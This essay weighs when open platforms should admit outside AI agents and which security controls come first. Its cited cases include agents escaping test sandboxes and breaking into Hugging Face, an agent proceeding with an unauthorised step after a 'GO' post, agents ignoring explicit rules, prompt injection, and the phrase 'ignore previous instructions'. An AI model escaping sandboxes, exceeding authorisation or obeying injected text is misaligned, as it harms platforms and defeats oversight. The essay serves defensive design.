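# When open platforms should admit third-party AI agents, and which security controls must come first

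## What a platform decides when it lets outside AI agents in

An open platform is a service that outsiders can join and contribute to without belonging to the organisation that runs it. Preprint servers, code hosts, forums and many public services are examples. Their rules developed around human contributors and simple scripts, but AI agents now use them too. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops handle agents, cites network data showing that crawling triggered by a user's request, such as asking an assistant to look something up, grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Platform operators therefore have to decide whether agents may hold accounts, what they may do and on what terms. Here, admission means a platform's decision to let an agent act under stated conditions.

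### Agents, people and scripts

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model with tools, running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a page or running a command, receives the result and picks the next action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used stricter criteria. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in its surroundings as well as converse, and handle vague instructions.

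A third-party agent is an AI system that acts on a platform but is run by someone other than the platform. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does. The user is the person the agent acts for. A researcher who runs an agent on her own machine to submit her papers is both operator and user. When a shopper asks a company's assistant to find a watch, the shopper is the user and the company is the operator.

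Agents differ from human users most visibly in speed and number. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on one problem in fluid mathematics and had a proof after 88 hours. In their own, much cheaper experiment, they gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect to take months to review. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Such work is harder for a preprint server to handle than spam, because moderators cannot simply discard it.

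Numbers also matter wherever a platform treats each account as a person. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape limits. A cap of ten posts a day per account does little against somebody who controls two hundred accounts. Such attacks are much older than language models, but attackers used to have to either write the posts by hand or use a script that produced similar ones, whereas agents can write a different post for each account.

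Agents also differ from people in how readily they obey what they read. A language model receives its instructions and the pages it opens as the same kind of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which carries authority. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Staufer and colleagues describe how security researchers found such weaknesses in 2025 in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Hostile text on a web page could pass for a command, and specially built links could extract data from services the user had connected. On an open platform, any comment box could contain such text, so an agent can do harm even when its operator is honest and its user means well.

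Agents, like scripts, are fast and numerous, but nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes older bots as deterministic programs with a single simple function, whereas agents choose among options, time their actions and change strategy. When eBay began to limit Muse, Meta's personal assistant, in the autumn of 2026, Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*. A reviewer who had approved Muse for browsing listings would probably not have listed that as one of its functions. A platform can review a script's program before admitting it, but for an agent it can review only the permissions.

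Government security agencies take a similar view. In joint guidance with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) names emergent behaviour and accountability gaps among the new risks of agents. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the guidance as warning that these risks become harder to predict, observe and contain as organisations give agents more authority. The guidance is for organisations that adopt agents for their own use. A platform that admits outsiders' agents usually knows less about them than these organisations know about theirs, because it chose neither the model nor the instructions.

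### Four routes onto a platform

**An agent can enter through a user's own login.** It drives a browser in which the user has already signed in, and the platform records an ordinary session. Meta told users of Muse that its browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. A website uses its robots.txt file to list, by name, which automated visitors may fetch what. Meta publishes no such name for Muse, so Amazon could not list it and relied instead on its terms of use with shoppers. Muse is not unusual. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, six of the 30 products they studied presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

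**An agent can enter through a registered account or programming interface.** The platform then knows it is dealing with software, because the operator has signed up for access. The agent usually sends its requests with an access token, a digital credential that shows what it is allowed to do. The platform can issue a token that permits reading but not posting, count the requests made with it and cancel it without changing anyone's password. But most tokens work for whoever holds them, so a stranger who gets a leaked token can do everything it permits. The Paypers reports that Shopify, an online-shop company, has opened its catalogue of a billion listings this way so that shoppers can set up agents to buy for them. The technical groundwork is common, since 20 of the 30 products in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside tools.

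Agents can reach a platform through software submitted to run there. Code hosts run tests on the code that contributors send in, and AI platforms process datasets and host small applications. The submission can contain an agent, or an agent elsewhere can act through it. The standard protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can run without reaching other systems. A sandbox's security depends on the services it can still contact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents escaped OpenAI's test sandboxes, which had no direct internet connection, through flaws in an internal service that the sandboxes used to fetch software packages.

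Some agents get in uninvited by crawling a site against its stated rules, using exposed credentials, or exploiting a flaw in the platform. At least one product in the index, Browser Use, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems.

The registered route is the only one where the platform learns about the agent beforehand and sets terms for it. Refusing agents closes that route first and does not by itself affect the others.

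### Why the kind of action matters

An action class is a group of actions that carry similar risk. Reading, posting, running code and spending are four that most platforms can tell apart, and a platform that makes one admission decision for all four will get some of them wrong.

An agent that reads pages burdens the platform mainly by using its capacity. Pattison and colleagues recount a case from 2000 in which a court stopped an auction aggregator whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. A platform can slow such a crawler down and lose little. Letting agents read private pages is riskier, since no one can take data back once it has left the platform.

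Some readers of a platform's posts are now agents. OpenAI describes a case from the July incident in which an agent paused before running code on another company's system, after noting in its written reasoning that the step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as permission and continued. Moderators can delete such a post, but a reader may have acted on it by then. The danger is greater on forums such as Moltbook, where the members are agents.

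Code that a platform runs for a contributor can reach systems that the contributor's account was never meant to access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can upload, describes such a case in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its servers automatically processed one malicious dataset, and from there the intruder reached internal credentials and several clusters of machines.

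When an agent spends money, a particular person bears any loss and may not be able to recover it. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October 2026 that some agents move money by using shared logins and reading the screen, and called these methods "not secure". Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Barnum warned customers they could be responsible for what an agent does if they hand over their login. Platforms that take no payments can face a similar problem if they hand out anything scarce. The Paypers describes how Muse could prevent other buyers from getting items on The RealReal, a second-hand fashion site, by repeatedly adding them to a cart.

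Maynard argues in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site* that companies should decide whether to admit traffic based on its purpose, rather than make one decision for a whole site. Maynard works for Akamai, which sells tools for doing this, but the cases above are enough to support the advice. They also suggest that one class of access can lead to another. An agent allowed only to read may find a token that permits uploads, and an upload may run code. The attack on Hugging Face followed roughly this path.

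### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test gave each agent a vulnerable program to exploit, and OpenAI had lowered the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability. Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and on 198 of the 898, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents that got stuck escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and searched for places that might hold the answers, including Hugging Face, where no person had told them to go.

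According to OpenAI, an agent gathered 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July 2026, agents were running commands on the company's servers on 11 July, and by 12 July they had taken more credentials from its production systems. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers. Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. The company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on other companies' machines. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026).

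The agents did little damage relative to the access they gained. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the test. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, when a language model that sorts its security alerts connected several signals. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but not which model was behind it or who was running it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI staff connected the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company announced the connection the next day. For most of a week, Hugging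 Face did not know which operator to contact about the attack.

Hugging Face had never admitted these agents, and a rule against agents would not have stopped them. They got in using ordinary users' credentials and an upload feature open to everyone. This is an extreme case and doesn't show how often agents attack. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software of its public product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test more than a hundredfold. But a hostile operator has no reason to keep such protections, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

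Refusing agents also works only partly in ordinary commerce. It can hinder a known company's product, as when Amazon shut Muse out on 20 September and eBay's limits made it unreliable. But platforms can block agents by accident. Engadget reports that Walmart's checks for human visitors stopped Muse, although Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners and had not meant to block it. Pattison and colleagues, who advocate users' right to send agents, describe a race in which each new barrier is soon bypassed. One can accept that account while rejecting the right.

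US law has also become less reliable for keeping agents out. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's agent off Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The order was preliminary and based on anti-hacking statutes, and the wider dispute continues. In practice, refusal works best against agents that identify themselves, which a platform has the least reason to fear.

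### When to admit, and what must come first

Platforms face two decisions that tend to get confused. The first is when to admit agents, if at all. This depends on what the platform and its users would gain and how much review and supervision its staff can take on, and a platform can have good reason to wait a long time. The second is which protections must be ready. A platform that processes uploads, issues tokens or stores private data needs some of them before it decides on admission, because it must already guard against uninvited agents. Others become necessary only when agents hold their own accounts. These include a way to tie each agent to its operator and a form of delegation (the user's grant of limited authority) that the platform can check. A platform that decides only whether to admit agents may refuse them all and still leave its upload system as exposed as Hugging Face's was.

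## Whether to open now, open in part or wait

For most platforms, opening in part is better than opening fully or waiting, provided that they decide separately for each class of action. Opening in part means gated admission: the platform limits agents by number, permissions or time, and widens access only after a trial meets criteria that staff set beforehand. There are strong reasons to open early for labelled comments and papers, and to wait on actions that nobody can undo.

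### The case for opening early

Agents already produce the kind of work that research platforms exist to collect. Between August and November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss preprints. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that agents on their platform, EinsteinArena, had improved on the best known results for 11 mathematical problems by May 2026. If a repository refuses such work, the agents' operators can submit it to another site or under a person's name.

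A platform that opens early also learns things it cannot work out in advance. Rules for human contributors rely on lasting identities and reputations, but an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent overnight. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) therefore treats the effect of any rule on agents as an open empirical question and recommends testing rules as experiments. A platform cannot get proof that its own rules work until it admits some agents. It can learn something from other platforms' trials, but little about how its own moderators will cope.

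Mistakes also do less harm at a small scale. The organisers of a 2025 conference for papers written and reviewed by AI systems made this argument on its website, calling the event a "controlled and low-risk environment" for developing norms of attribution and verification (Agents4Science, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, 2025).

People may also hide an agent's involvement. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes how reviewers for a conference in April 2025 accepted three of four papers by "Carl" without knowing that Carl was an AI system built by a company, the Autoscience Institute. People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees, but the reviewers could not take that into account either. Smithsonian Magazine quotes James Zou of Stanford, speaking about the Agents4Science conference, as saying that there is "still some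 stigma" about using AI, which gives people an incentive to hide it. If Zou is right, a platform that bans agents will still receive their work, but it will be unlabelled, so moderators won't know to check the code.

### The case for waiting

A platform that waits can still open later, but opening too early may do damage that closing again will not repair. For example, staff can withdraw a false medical preprint, but a patient may already have changed treatment because of it. It therefore makes sense to give up some of the benefits of opening sooner, even if harm is unlikely.

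Much of the risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. Carl's reviewers gave their time to a company's test without knowing it was a test. Hugging Face had no part in the OpenAI test whose agents attacked it. On a repository, operators and the platform would get most of the benefit from early opening, while volunteer reviewers and readers would bear much of the harm. That imbalance is an objection to opening early even if the total benefit is larger than the total harm.

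The third concern is trust. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* warns that automated submissions could overwhelm a peer-review system already under strain. The quality of unscreened agent work makes the warning credible. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, had nine agents each attempt the problems from 15 papers. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match its own code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. A reader who often meets such papers and cannot tell them from sound ones will start to discount everything on the site, including the work of careful human authors.

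Waiting may also bring better contributors. The best agent in that test passed the integrity checks on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. But more capable models are also better at breaking into systems, so a platform should not expect waiting to make admission safer overall.

Most of the benefits of opening early come from agents reading, commenting and submitting papers under a label. None of these benefits requires an agent to open private files or delete records, where the argument from irreversible harm is strongest. The cases for opening early and for waiting conflict mainly over trust, because a flood of poor papers damages trust through the actions a platform has most reason to allow. The damage depends partly on the number of agents and on what the platform checks before it publishes.

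### Who may join existing research platforms

Platforms for research agents differ in whom they admit. Agent4Science, from Chenhao Tan's team at the University of Chicago (not the similarly named Stanford conference), is a social network on which only agents take part. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, people give each agent a personality and an area of expertise, then watch the agents share papers, write reviews and debate. The team invites collaborators and offers Flamebird, an open-source program for building agents to run there. Outsiders can therefore contribute, but through agents made for the purpose.

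ClawInstitute, a "research exchange for AI scientists" (Zitnik Lab, *Claw Institute*, 2026), began with agents launched by its own makers. *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) reports that Ada Fang and Shanghua Gao of Harvard started a group of agents and gave them a library of more than 1,000 scientific tools. In an early trial, the agents proposed mutations to make a protein work better. The researchers revealed results from past laboratory experiments in rounds, and the agents used each round's results to choose their next proposals. A timer the team calls a heartbeat keeps the agents working day and night without supervision.

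The protein trial shows how much a platform can permit when it knows every participant and controls what their actions can affect. The agents could not spoil the experiments because people had already done them. Fang also found that agents talking among themselves produced nothing useful until a person set a direction, and warned that agents tend to be alike and to agree with one another. On an open platform, where nobody sets a common direction, agents would probably produce more low-value material than ClawInstitute's did.

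Neither project had to deal with agents sent by strangers for unknown purposes, which is the usual situation for a code host or preprint server. The alphaXiv experiment comes closer because its agents belonged to many organisations.

### The alphaXiv experiment

The experiment ran for twelve weeks, from 19 August to 12 November 2026. Each of the 35 laboratories chose its agents' models, research topics and budget. The agents then read the literature, formed hypotheses, wrote code, ran computational experiments and published manuscripts on a shared platform, attaching the code and data. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

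Press accounts agree on 936 studies, or about 27 per laboratory, but differ on the number of agents. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), reports "almost 1,000" agents. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* gives 936. It quotes the study's co-authors as writing that each agent "typically led a single study", which explains how the numbers of agents and studies could be the same.

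Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent human preprints, without being told which were which. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored higher on average for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00) and for how well their claims fitted the evidence (9.32 against 7.23). The human papers scored higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04). The gap in originality was much wider on another measure, with 89% of the human papers introducing a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

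The high scores for rigour need caution, because the study also found that AI reviewers that read only the text overlooked errors in the code. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers reran the experiments and caught flaws that reading alone had missed. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report on the study, adds that when important criticisms were tested against the code and data, the main conclusion was overturned in 77 of 156 cases. That rate can't be applied to all 936 papers, because those cases all began with a serious criticism. It is still a strong reason for a repository to require code and data from agents, and to run the code before relying on a paper's results.

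The experiment is encouraging for platforms deciding on what terms to admit agents backed by a laboratory. The laboratory's budget limited how much its agents could produce, and staff knew whom to ask about a bad paper. The agents also often retracted mistaken claims publicly before publication.

But the experiment cannot show that affiliation with a laboratory caused the agents' good behaviour, because it had no comparison group of unaffiliated agents. Laboratories that join a public study also have a reputation to protect, unlike spammers. The work was entirely computational, and the laboratories reported their own levels of human intervention. People still had to sort through 936 papers afterwards to decide which deserved attention. That is a large job, and it would be continuous if a platform opened permanently.

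### How a gate changes the expected harm

A simple formula shows what a platform gains by starting small. It uses the detection delay, which is the time between a harmful action and the moment the platform notices it:

expected harmful actions before detection = agents × actions per agent per day × detection delay in days × share of actions that are harmful

In a hypothetical open research repository, each agent makes 50 write actions a day, such as posting a comment or uploading a file, and 0.1% of those actions are harmful. If the repository opens fully to 2,000 agents and its staff take three days to notice a problem, the expected number of harmful actions in that time is 2,000 × 50 × 3 × 0.001 = 300. In a first trial with 20 agents and a delay of half a day, it is 20 × 50 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5.

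The trial reduces the expected number 600-fold. Having fewer agents would alone cut it by a factor of 100, from 300 to 3, and faster detection would alone cut it by a factor of six, to 50.

In practice, the number of agents and the detection delay are linked. The 20 agents in the invented trial make 1,000 write actions a day. If each check takes 30 seconds, one moderator can check them all in a little over eight hours. At full opening, the same work would take about a hundred moderators. If a platform grows without better automatic checks, its detection delay will grow too, and harm will rise faster than the number of agents.

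The figures in the formula are guesses and may be far off. The invented rate of 50 actions a day may be much too high, since agents on alphaXiv averaged only about one message or manuscript a week over twelve weeks. The harmful share of 0.1% may be too low. If the repository counts a paper as harmful when its numbers contradict its evidence, the results of *Into the Unknown* suggest a share hundreds of times higher for unscreened papers. A trial lets the platform replace these guesses with its own measurements. At the invented rates, 20 agents would commit about one harmful action a day, which would give staff about 30 cases to study in a month.

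The result is also an average, and agents' mistakes may come in clusters. Törnberg points out that agents with different names may share a model and therefore its errors. If all 20 agents in the trial read the same comment containing a prompt injection, they might all obey it within minutes. An expected 0.5 is compatible with weeks of no harmful actions followed by 20 at once.

The formula is a poor guide to rare, severe actions. Suppose the invented repository lets agents delete records permanently, and one write action in a million deletes a whole collection. The trial's agents make 500 write actions during each half-day delay, so the formula gives a seemingly negligible 0.0005 harmful actions before detection. Over a year, the same 20 agents make 365,000 write actions, and the chance of at least one such deletion is about 30%. Faster detection would not help, because the first deletion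 already destroys the collection. The formula also counts the loss of a collection as one harmful action, the same as a rude comment.

Only permissions can prevent an agent from taking an action such as deletion. If the agent's access token does not allow deletion, the platform rejects the request, whatever led the agent to make it. Telling the agent not to delete anything is a much weaker control. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave advanced agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Those lapses were harmless, but a platform should assume that agents may ignore its posted rules too. Permissions can also fail if the software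 that enforces them has a flaw, so the part of the system that agents use should have no access to the most dangerous functions.

### Opening one action class at a time

Given these results, a platform should open one action class at a time, and only when its harm is bounded, reversible and noticed quickly. The bound limits the harm from any single action, which the formula leaves out. Noticing harm quickly keeps the number of harmful actions low. If those actions are reversible, staff must spend time repairing them, but there is no permanent loss. An action class that fails any of these tests should stay closed until the platform makes a change that lets it pass, such as adding a holding queue.

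Applied to the invented repository, the rule gives the following order.

| Action class | Is the harm bounded? | Can staff reverse it? | Will staff notice quickly? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public papers | Yes, with a speed limit | Yes, by slowing or blocking the agent | Yes, from traffic records | Open first |
| Posting labelled comments | Yes, with a daily quota | Mostly, though some readers may already have acted | Yes, if staff check every day | Open next, to a few agents |
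| Submitting papers | Yes, with a quota | Yes, while the paper is in a holding queue | Only if someone runs the code | Open when reviewers have time |
| Running code on the repository's servers | Only if the sandbox holds | Not if the code reaches credentials | Often not | Wait |
| Reading private files or deleting records | No | No | Often too late | Keep closed |

Platforms can easily overestimate how reversible a post is. By the time staff delete a comment, the platform may already have emailed it to subscribers. Holding a post briefly before publication makes it much easier to reverse but slows discussion.

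Opening the classes separately makes problems easier to trace. If complaints double after a single change, staff know which change to investigate, rather than having to guess among three made at once. Separate openings also give staff a chance to find out whether one permission leads to another.

Preprint servers already separate experiments from their main service. In June 2026, openRxiv (2026), the organisation behind bioRxiv and medRxiv, announced a "structured program" for testing new approaches to research communication on top of its collection of preprints. A platform could trial agent accounts in a similar way, although openRxiv's programme is not such a trial.

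Some platforms should still only let agents read for now. A volunteer forum whose moderators check it twice a week cannot notice harmful posts quickly, so even a trial with five agents would fail the test. The forum first needs to find more moderators or better tools.

### Fairness and disguise

Restricting admission can favour large firms. If a trial has 20 places, staff will be tempted to give them to names they recognise, and a company with a legal department can complete the forms more easily than a researcher working alone. Törnberg proposes that operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' work, but concedes that this could become a barrier to entry. He also warns that established participants may gain control over how newcomers are judged. The alphaXiv experiment drew on laboratories, some linked to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich. A platform that copied its terms would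 exclude independent researchers, even those with good agents.

EinsteinArena, by contrast, does not ask who runs an agent, to encourage broad participation. A new agent only has to solve a puzzle that takes little computation to solve once but a lot to solve thousands of times. This works for EinsteinArena because a program scores every solution, so the platform can judge an answer without knowing who sent it. A repository has no program that can tell whether a paper about a disease is sound, and its staff need someone to contact when it is not.

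A platform can require a responsible operator and accept individuals as well as institutions in that role. It can publish its conditions and draw the trial places by lot among all applicants who meet them. If it allocates places by operator rather than by agent, a firm with a thousand agents gets no more places than a student with one. Applicants whom staff reject should be able to appeal to someone independent, as Törnberg recommends for decisions of this kind.

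Removing the gate would not make access equal either, because the operator with the most agents would take up most of the reviewers' time. Requiring a computational puzzle would favor whoever owns the most computers. A fair gate will still exclude people who cannot safely reveal their identity, even in confidence to the platform, and some of them would have contributed good work.

The other objection is that restricting admission leads operators to disguise their agents. An operator who is refused can run the agent through an ordinary user's account, and the platform can then neither label the agent nor control it. Zou's remark about stigma supports this, but it concerns researchers' incentives and doesn't show how many operators would cheat.

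The temptation to disguise an agent as a person depends on what the platform withholds from labelled agents. If labelled agents can read and comment early, through a programming interface that is more reliable than driving a browser, most honest operators have little reason to disguise theirs. The platform can further discourage disguise by giving labelled agents a higher quota than ordinary accounts and closing any disguised accounts it catches. It should also apply its limits on dangerous actions to every account, so that an agent posing as a person can do only what any stranger could. On a well-run platform, that does not include deleting other people's records.

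Honest operators may still see less scrupulous competitors get in ahead of them. They will be more willing to wait if they know how long the wait will be. The platform should therefore publish the trial's end date and the criteria for what happens next, because a "temporary" limit with no end date gives even patient operators a reason to cheat.

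## The controls that must exist before the first agent, and their order

Even a trial with a few agents needs working controls on its first day, and some controls depend on others. A platform should first isolate its own data and internal processes. It then needs accounts that staff can tell apart and revoke, then permissions and quotas, then logs and alerts that identify the agent responsible. Before any agent is allowed to write to the platform, staff must also be able to restore what it damages. A team can build several of these controls at once, but each must pass its tests before anyone relies on the next.

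### What each control depends on

Isolation means that a request from outside can reach only the data and functions intended for it. It comes first because every later control is a record in the platform's systems, such as a list of accounts, a table of permissions, a log or a backup. An intruder who can write to those records can give a token new permissions and then delete the log entry that shows the change. At Hugging Face, an attacker used one malicious dataset to reach internal credentials, and limits on ordinary accounts no longer restricted what the attacker could do.

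Isolation also has to cover every path. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 attacks on four popular agent programs that people run on their own machines. None of the four stopped every attack. OpenClaw, the best known, does not use a sandbox by default and stopped none of the 16. IronClaw, which its developers built for security, uses a sandbox, but a minor mistake let attackers change its configuration. Nanobot resisted all five attacks on its sandbox but still let one user extract another user's data because it did not keep their sessions separate. A platform could likewise have an excellent sandbox for uploads but still leave its database open for anyone to read. The results also mean that a stranger may already control an honest operator's agent when it arrives, so a platform cannot rely on the agent's own safeguards.

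Once outsiders cannot alter the account records, the platform can give each agent its own account and token. Staff can then revoke a faulty agent's credentials so that its next request fails. If ten agents share a token, staff can stop the faulty one only by stopping all ten. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and partners, May 2026) describes a customer-support agent that keeps using old approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components. A platform's servers can similarly rely on a stored approval and keep accepting a token that staff have revoked. The guidance recommends checking authorisation at every request and issuing credentials that expire when the job ends. Expiry helps most when nobody has noticed a theft, because staff would not know to revoke the stolen credentials.

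A platform needs accounts before it can assign permissions or quotas (caps on how much an account or operator may do in a given time). It can limit requests by network address without accounts, and this is worth doing against crawlers. But an operator can switch addresses, and unrelated agents in the same data centre may share one. Permissions should follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an account only the access its task needs, and the platform cannot apply that rule to a visitor it does not recognise.

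A log is only as reliable as the accounts it records. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments under the agent's identity. The log looks legitimate, which delays detection. Agents must also be unable to edit the log. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, a person could tamper with the log files of three of the four programs just by exchanging messages with the agent. Alerts rely on the same logs, so if the log does not record the account, staff can see from an alert that something is wrong but not which agent to stop.

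Rollback restores a platform's content or settings to an earlier state. It needs a backup that agents cannot reach and a log of the changes each agent made. Without that log, staff can only restore the whole site to an earlier time, which erases everyone's work since then. Agents that only read do not damage content, so a platform that starts with read-only access can finish its rollback system during that stage.

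Isolation also depends to some extent on logging, since staff often learn from their logs that isolation has failed. Hugging Face discovered its intruder through security alerts. A basic security log should therefore exist from the start. But a log cannot stop a breach, and an intruder who can edit the log may be able to hide the breach from staff.

### Moltbook, a launch in the reverse order

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, although *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of the site, gives 27 January. Schlicht said publicly that AI had built the site from his design and that he had written none of the code. The site became famous within days, while its database still lacked the access rules it needed. Moltbook added them only after outside researchers reported the gap.

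Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that lets web pages query a hosted database directly. Each page contains a key that identifies the site's database. Showing visitors this key is safe as long as the database has row-level security, a set of rules that limit which rows each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key from the page's code could query the database like an administrator. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, its researchers found the key within minutes by browsing the site as normal users.

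Moltbook's missing database rules exposed about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some conversations, agents had shared keys for OpenAI's services, so the leak reached accounts at another company. A Moltbook token gave its holder full control of an agent's account. According to BeyondMachines' *Researcher reports that AI social network Moltbook leaks all AI agent authentication*, the tokens were also the site's only means of recognising an agent. The missing database rules therefore defeated the account system too, because a post under a well-known agent's name could have come from anyone.

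The researchers could also change any post, and proved it by rewriting the title and text of a live one. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so about 17,000 owners were able to register 1.5 million agents.

Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw and spent several hours trying to reach the founders through social media, BeyondMachines reports. 404 Media reported the flaw on 31 January in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Its reporters checked the flaw by modifying O'Reilly's account with his permission, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. Wiz's published timeline shows how the repair went.

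| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | The researchers message Moltbook's maintainer on X |
| 22:06 | They report the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | It closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | The researchers find that anyone can still modify posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks writing |
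| 00:50 | The researchers find more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes all remaining tables |

Moltbook finished the repair quickly, just under three hours after the first report. But it closed tables as the researchers named them, and strangers could still rewrite posts for 75 minutes after the first fix. If the team had first denied all access to every table and then restored what the site needed, it would also have closed the gaps that nobody had found yet.

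Closing the tables did not invalidate any tokens that had already been copied, so the isolation failure also forced Moltbook to go offline and reset every agent's key. *The Moltbook Illusion* dates its restart to 3 February. Nobody outside the company could tell which posts, votes and scores from those days were genuine. Once Moltbook had blocked writing, the researchers could not reverse their own test edit to a post, and the team deleted the post a few hours later. With a tested rollback system, staff could have restored the original text.

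### Why write access was worse than the leak

A doctored post may mislead a person who reads it, but an agent may also carry out the instructions in it. Schlicht said that agents checked Moltbook about every half hour, so an attacker who put a prompt injection into a popular post could have reached many of them before any person looked. Editing an existing post would also have been more effective than writing a new one, because the old post already had readers and an author they knew.

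The effects can outlast the post. Many agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, which, like ClawInstitute, uses a heartbeat timer to start background tasks such as checking feeds. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that text an agent reads in the background can enter its long-term memory without any record of the source, whereas a search the user requests usually returns a reference the user can inspect. The agent may later present the text as its own knowledge. Moltbook could restore the post and cancel a leaked token itself, but it could not clean the memories of agents on other people's machines.

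Some Moltbook users were already trying to manipulate agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned the site's posts and comments and found 5,105 matches for phrases typical of such attempts, including "ignore previous instructions". Some matches are probably innocent, because the search also counted words such as "override", which appear in ordinary technical discussion. Wiz does not report that anyone planted instructions through the open database, so such an attack remains hypothetical.

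The leak was serious. Anyone who could read the database could take an agent's token and post as that agent. The 35,000 leaked email addresses can't be made private again, and anyone with a leaked OpenAI key can run up charges for its owner. On a forum for patients, the exposure of private messages would probably be worse than any unauthorized edit. But where agents act on what they read, staff who discover that both read and write access are open should close write access first. Moltbook closed read access first, apparently because nobody had yet checked whether write access was open.

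### Controls that can wait

Reputation scores are useless on the first day because no agent has a history on the platform. Later, they will be only as reliable as the votes and logs used to calculate them. Wiz published a record for one top-ranked agent, KingMolt, with a score of 502,223 in the same exposed table as its token, and no reader could have known whether the agent had earned that score. The joint guidance recommends reputation and trust scores, with deductions for unusual behaviour, which makes sense for an organisation that has run its agents for months. An open platform can add scores once a trial has produced reliable records.

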